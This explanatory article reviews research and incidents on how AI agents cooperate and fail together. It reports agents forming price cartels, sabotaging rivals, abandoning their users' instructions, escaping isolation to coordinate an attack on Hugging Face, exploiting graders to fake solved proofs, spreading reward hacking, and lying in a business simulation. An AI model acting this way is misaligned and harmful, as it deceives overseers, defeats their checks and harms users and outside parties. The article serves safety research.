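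Correlated errors also do more damage in a shared environment, because agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They began checking for free slots up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests while the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent checking that often might do little harm, so a test of a single agent could easily miss the problem.

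Agents can also cooperate well at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list.

### Scattered facts and a lying source

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small model did worse than guessing when they had to pool scattered evidence. Anthropic ran a similar test with much stronger models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one.

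Over 400 trials per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. Tossing a coin for the whole group would have been right 50% of the time. This kind of discussion can therefore work with a strong enough model, but a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, about 15 points better than even the best groups.

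Another test measured whether agents could recognise a bad source. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lying rate rose, accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

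Making agents more trusting would help when the facts are scattered but hurt when the scout lies. Anthropic concludes that an agent's trust must depend on the source and the situation. Balanced persuasion training had a similar aim for discussions between two models, but it taught a model when to accept an answer. Learning over time which of several partners to believe is harder.

### Conflicting instructions

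Agents at work may receive conflicting instructions, so they may not share the interest in the outcome that cooperative learning assumes. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same server program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They stopped their rivals' programs, locked accounts and disguised their own code. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. More capable models were not always more restrained, since agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

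Agents can reach a truce that their users would not want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by testing which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which is a safer response to instructions that can't all be followed.

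### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

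ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as instructed. Agents given such tasks tried to trick the automated scorer and shared what they learned. Some of their experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task.

One agent volunteered to provoke a restart of its own environment and never reported back, and the others warned the group not to try it again. Another promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, then tried to put this off for two hours. A partner pressed it to go through with it, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have gone ahead. But agents did not always put the group first. The agent that had invented a way to send back information about the scorer removed that mechanism shortly before finishing, because it judged the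 risk to its own task too high.

Many of the agents that made these sacrifices believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One that had a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Helping others was also a less common motive for joining the attack on Hugging Face than the more dramatic cases suggest. Among 100 agents that joined around the attack's busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers or the group, and some expressed both.

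Cooperation made the agents more capable but did much less to keep them safe. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. In one case, an agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none did so.

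The group also spent days acting on the false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained without solving the tasks. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers like this, but they did not rely on it because of this belief. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the answers would have passed. The agents did correct some other mistakes. When one predicted a wave of restarts and the prediction failed, others quickly rejected its theory. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, since an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and could not easily report its score.

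The three investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and expect that others remain, so the counts of motives are rough.

### Cheating and whistleblowing

The agents in a Google DeepMind experiment responded differently to cheating. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 unproved mathematical statements. It told them to collaborate, forbade cheating, and provided a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for the others to study.

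The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a hard one. The trick spread through the library just as real proofs did, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter began auditing others' work, boycotting or filing complaints. The grader's results showed every problem as solved, but perhaps only about half of the solutions were real.

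DeepMind's instructions or its open channels may explain the whistleblowing, since the agents in the OpenAI incident had no approved way to talk to one another, but the two groups also differed in membership. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that agents were unlikely to find the OpenAI message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The board therefore attracted agents that had less reason to object, whereas DeepMind's group included all 100 agents from the start.

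A single run can't show how many agents copied the trick and how many would have cheated anyway, but controlled experiments can start to separate the two. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours did, so they could not have copied a neighbour. The researchers suspected that large teams or failing teammates might also encourage cheating, so they compared teams of 7 with teams of 256, and agents that saw no earlier work with agents that saw six honest colleagues fail a faulty test. All these influences could have been present at once in DeepMind's run.

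### Catalogues of failure

Other researchers have sorted failures from many systems into types. The best-known catalogue, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), lists 14 types under three headings. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which describes the catalogue as based on more than 200 records of runs in seven agent frameworks. The examples in the first two rows come from *LumiMAS* (2025), and those in the third from *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

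| Heading | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent ignores a requirement of the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information, ignores a partner's contribution or restarts a conversation without its context |
| Verification | 21% | The system checks its output inadequately or not at all |

Joint training seems best suited to the middle row. An agent that withholds a useful fact or ignores good advice tends to lower the group's reward, so training can discourage both habits. It can't do much about ambiguous developer instructions, which also fall under specification. Whether it reduces verification failures depends on what the reward measures, since agents trained with a weak check may learn to satisfy only that check.

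Cemri and colleagues later published a larger set of more than 1,600 records. They argue that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because a badly designed organisation can fail even when its members are capable. Anthropic's tests only partly support this. Newer models completed more shared work, combined scattered facts better and resolved more conflicts, but some did so by avoiding shared files or by using force first.

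A list of failures has limited value for prediction. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a developer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 types it is most likely to show. A list drawn only from failed runs also can't show which habits caused the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer catalogue, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, to trace how mistakes spread and how a group comes to agree on them. Agents may often ignore a partner in such discussions, but they may do so just as often in successful ones, where the ignored partner was wrong. Researchers would have to count how often this happens in both to know whether it matters.

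### Did training make the agents cooperate?

Developers rarely describe how they trained a commercial system to delegate, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K2.5, a model it released in 2026. The model learned to act as an orchestrator that assigns work to helper agents. The helpers' weights stayed frozen to make it clear which agent deserved credit for a result, so the helpers never learned to work with the orchestrator. Because this training is one-sided, like tandem training, Kimi K2.5's performance can't show what happens when every member of a group learns.

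Some research systems train both the leader and the helpers. Zeng and colleagues describe WideSeek-R1, which uses one shared model for all its agents. The helpers produce most of the training examples, so the system adjusts the weight of each agent's work to keep them from dominating the updates. M-GRPO trains separate models for the leader and the helpers.

A model rewarded for carrying out an orchestrator's assignments may also learn to obey other agents that give it orders. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission,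 across separate test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, but this is unconfirmed.

In an analysis of the incident reported in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociology researcher Or Rubin suggests three other reasons why an agent might give up its own task. Training for helpfulness may have made the agent easy to pressure, it may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or it may have learned to do so from rewards for a shared goal. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and all three could be true at once.

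The available evidence can't separate them, because nobody has run the same model with and without cooperative training on the same tasks. Comparing different models doesn't solve this. Sonnet 5 shared files better than its predecessors, for instance, but it may also be better at programming, and Anthropic doesn't say what changed in its training.

Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it supports the idea that training can change how agents treat one another. However, a new model usually differs from the last in other ways too, and the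 training in question taught Claude to withstand other agents rather than to help them.
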